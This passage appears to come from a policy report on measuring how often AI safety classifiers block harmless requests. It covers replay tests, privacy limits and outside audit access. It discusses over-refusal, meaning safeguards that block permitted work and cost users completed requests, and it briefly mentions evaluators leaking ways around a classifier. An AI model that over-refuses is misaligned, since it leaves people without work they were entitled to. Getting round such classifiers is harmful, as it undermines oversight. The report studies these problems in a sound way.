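That assumes the requests are independent, so the sample should include no more than a few from any one customer. The loss is the difference multiplied by the rate at which harmless requests are blocked. If 8 in every thousand requests are blocked, half of those are harmless, and the difference is 0.20, users lose 8 × 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.8 completed requests per thousand.

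*Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, a small precedent, put harmless multiple-choice exam questions to Fable 5 and counted how many the classifier blocked, with Opus 4.8 as the control. Exam questions are easy to share and raise no privacy problem, but they are a poor substitute for a security team's real work. The study warns that its rates describe only the time of measurement, so a replay test should record the classifier's version as well as the model's.

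The test misses much dual-use work, because reviewers who keep only harmless requests will discard most of what a vaccine researcher or penetration tester needs. The company could cover much of this work with a second sample, by taking requests that verified users sent to Mythos and running them on Fable with all its safeguards. These requests are likely to be legitimate because the users were vetted, though verified users' work may still differ from that of people who never applied.

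Neither sample includes work that people never attempted or the time they lost by rewording requests. Long agent sessions are also hard to reproduce, because websites and other outside systems change. The company would have to restore saved copies of those systems or exclude the sessions and report how many it left out.

Privacy is a bigger obstacle than statistics, because blocked requests may contain a client's code or a patient's records. Customers should be able to opt out, and the company should remove identifying details before experts see the text. Customers who store their own data could run the test on their own systems and return only the grades. Amazon Bedrock doesn't yet support human review of automated safety flags, so requests there might have to wait. The test also carries some security risk, since reviewers might label a harmful request as harmless and Mythos might then answer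 it, so the company should run it in a closed environment and never release the answers.

### What an outside auditor could see

A company that chooses the sample, grades the answers and writes the report could bias the results in its own favor. An outside auditor could check the underlying material without making it public.

| Part of the report | The public sees | The auditor also sees |
|---|---|---|
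| Applications and admissions | Totals and waiting times by tier | Rejected applications and the reasons |
| Blocks per thousand requests | Quarterly rates by broad field | Rates by narrow topic and changes to the classifiers |
| Replay test | Average difference and margin of error | The requests, answers and individual grades |
| Members' results, where a company reports them | Average and spread | Every member's result, including failures and flaws under embargo |

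METR's review of Mythos 5.1 shows that companies will share private information with outsiders. METR received scores on 212 benchmarks, interviewed an Anthropic researcher and had access to the model for 10 business days. It also used another source that it could not disclose. The review was about the model's ability to do AI research, but a similar arrangement could cover the burden that safeguards place on legitimate users.

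In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) argue that outside access makes it harder for developers to publish only their best results. They also warn that an evaluator who learns how a classifier works could leak ways around it, and that one who works for several developers might carry trade secrets between them. They suggest confidentiality agreements, temporary accounts, on-site reading rooms and secure enclaves, which let outsiders run an analysis without seeing the raw data. Enclaves have practical drawbacks, such as requiring all parties to be online at the same time.

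Lack of time may limit evaluations more than secrecy does. Charnock and colleagues note that two outside organizations had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5, and that limits on how fast evaluators can send requests may leave them with too little data for statistically significant results. Experts would probably need more than a week to grade 1,000 answers to security and biology requests.

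If the confidentiality agreement let the company veto unwelcome findings, publication could become selective again. The auditor and the company should therefore agree before the test which statistics the auditor will publish, and limit the company's review to removing dangerous or private details.
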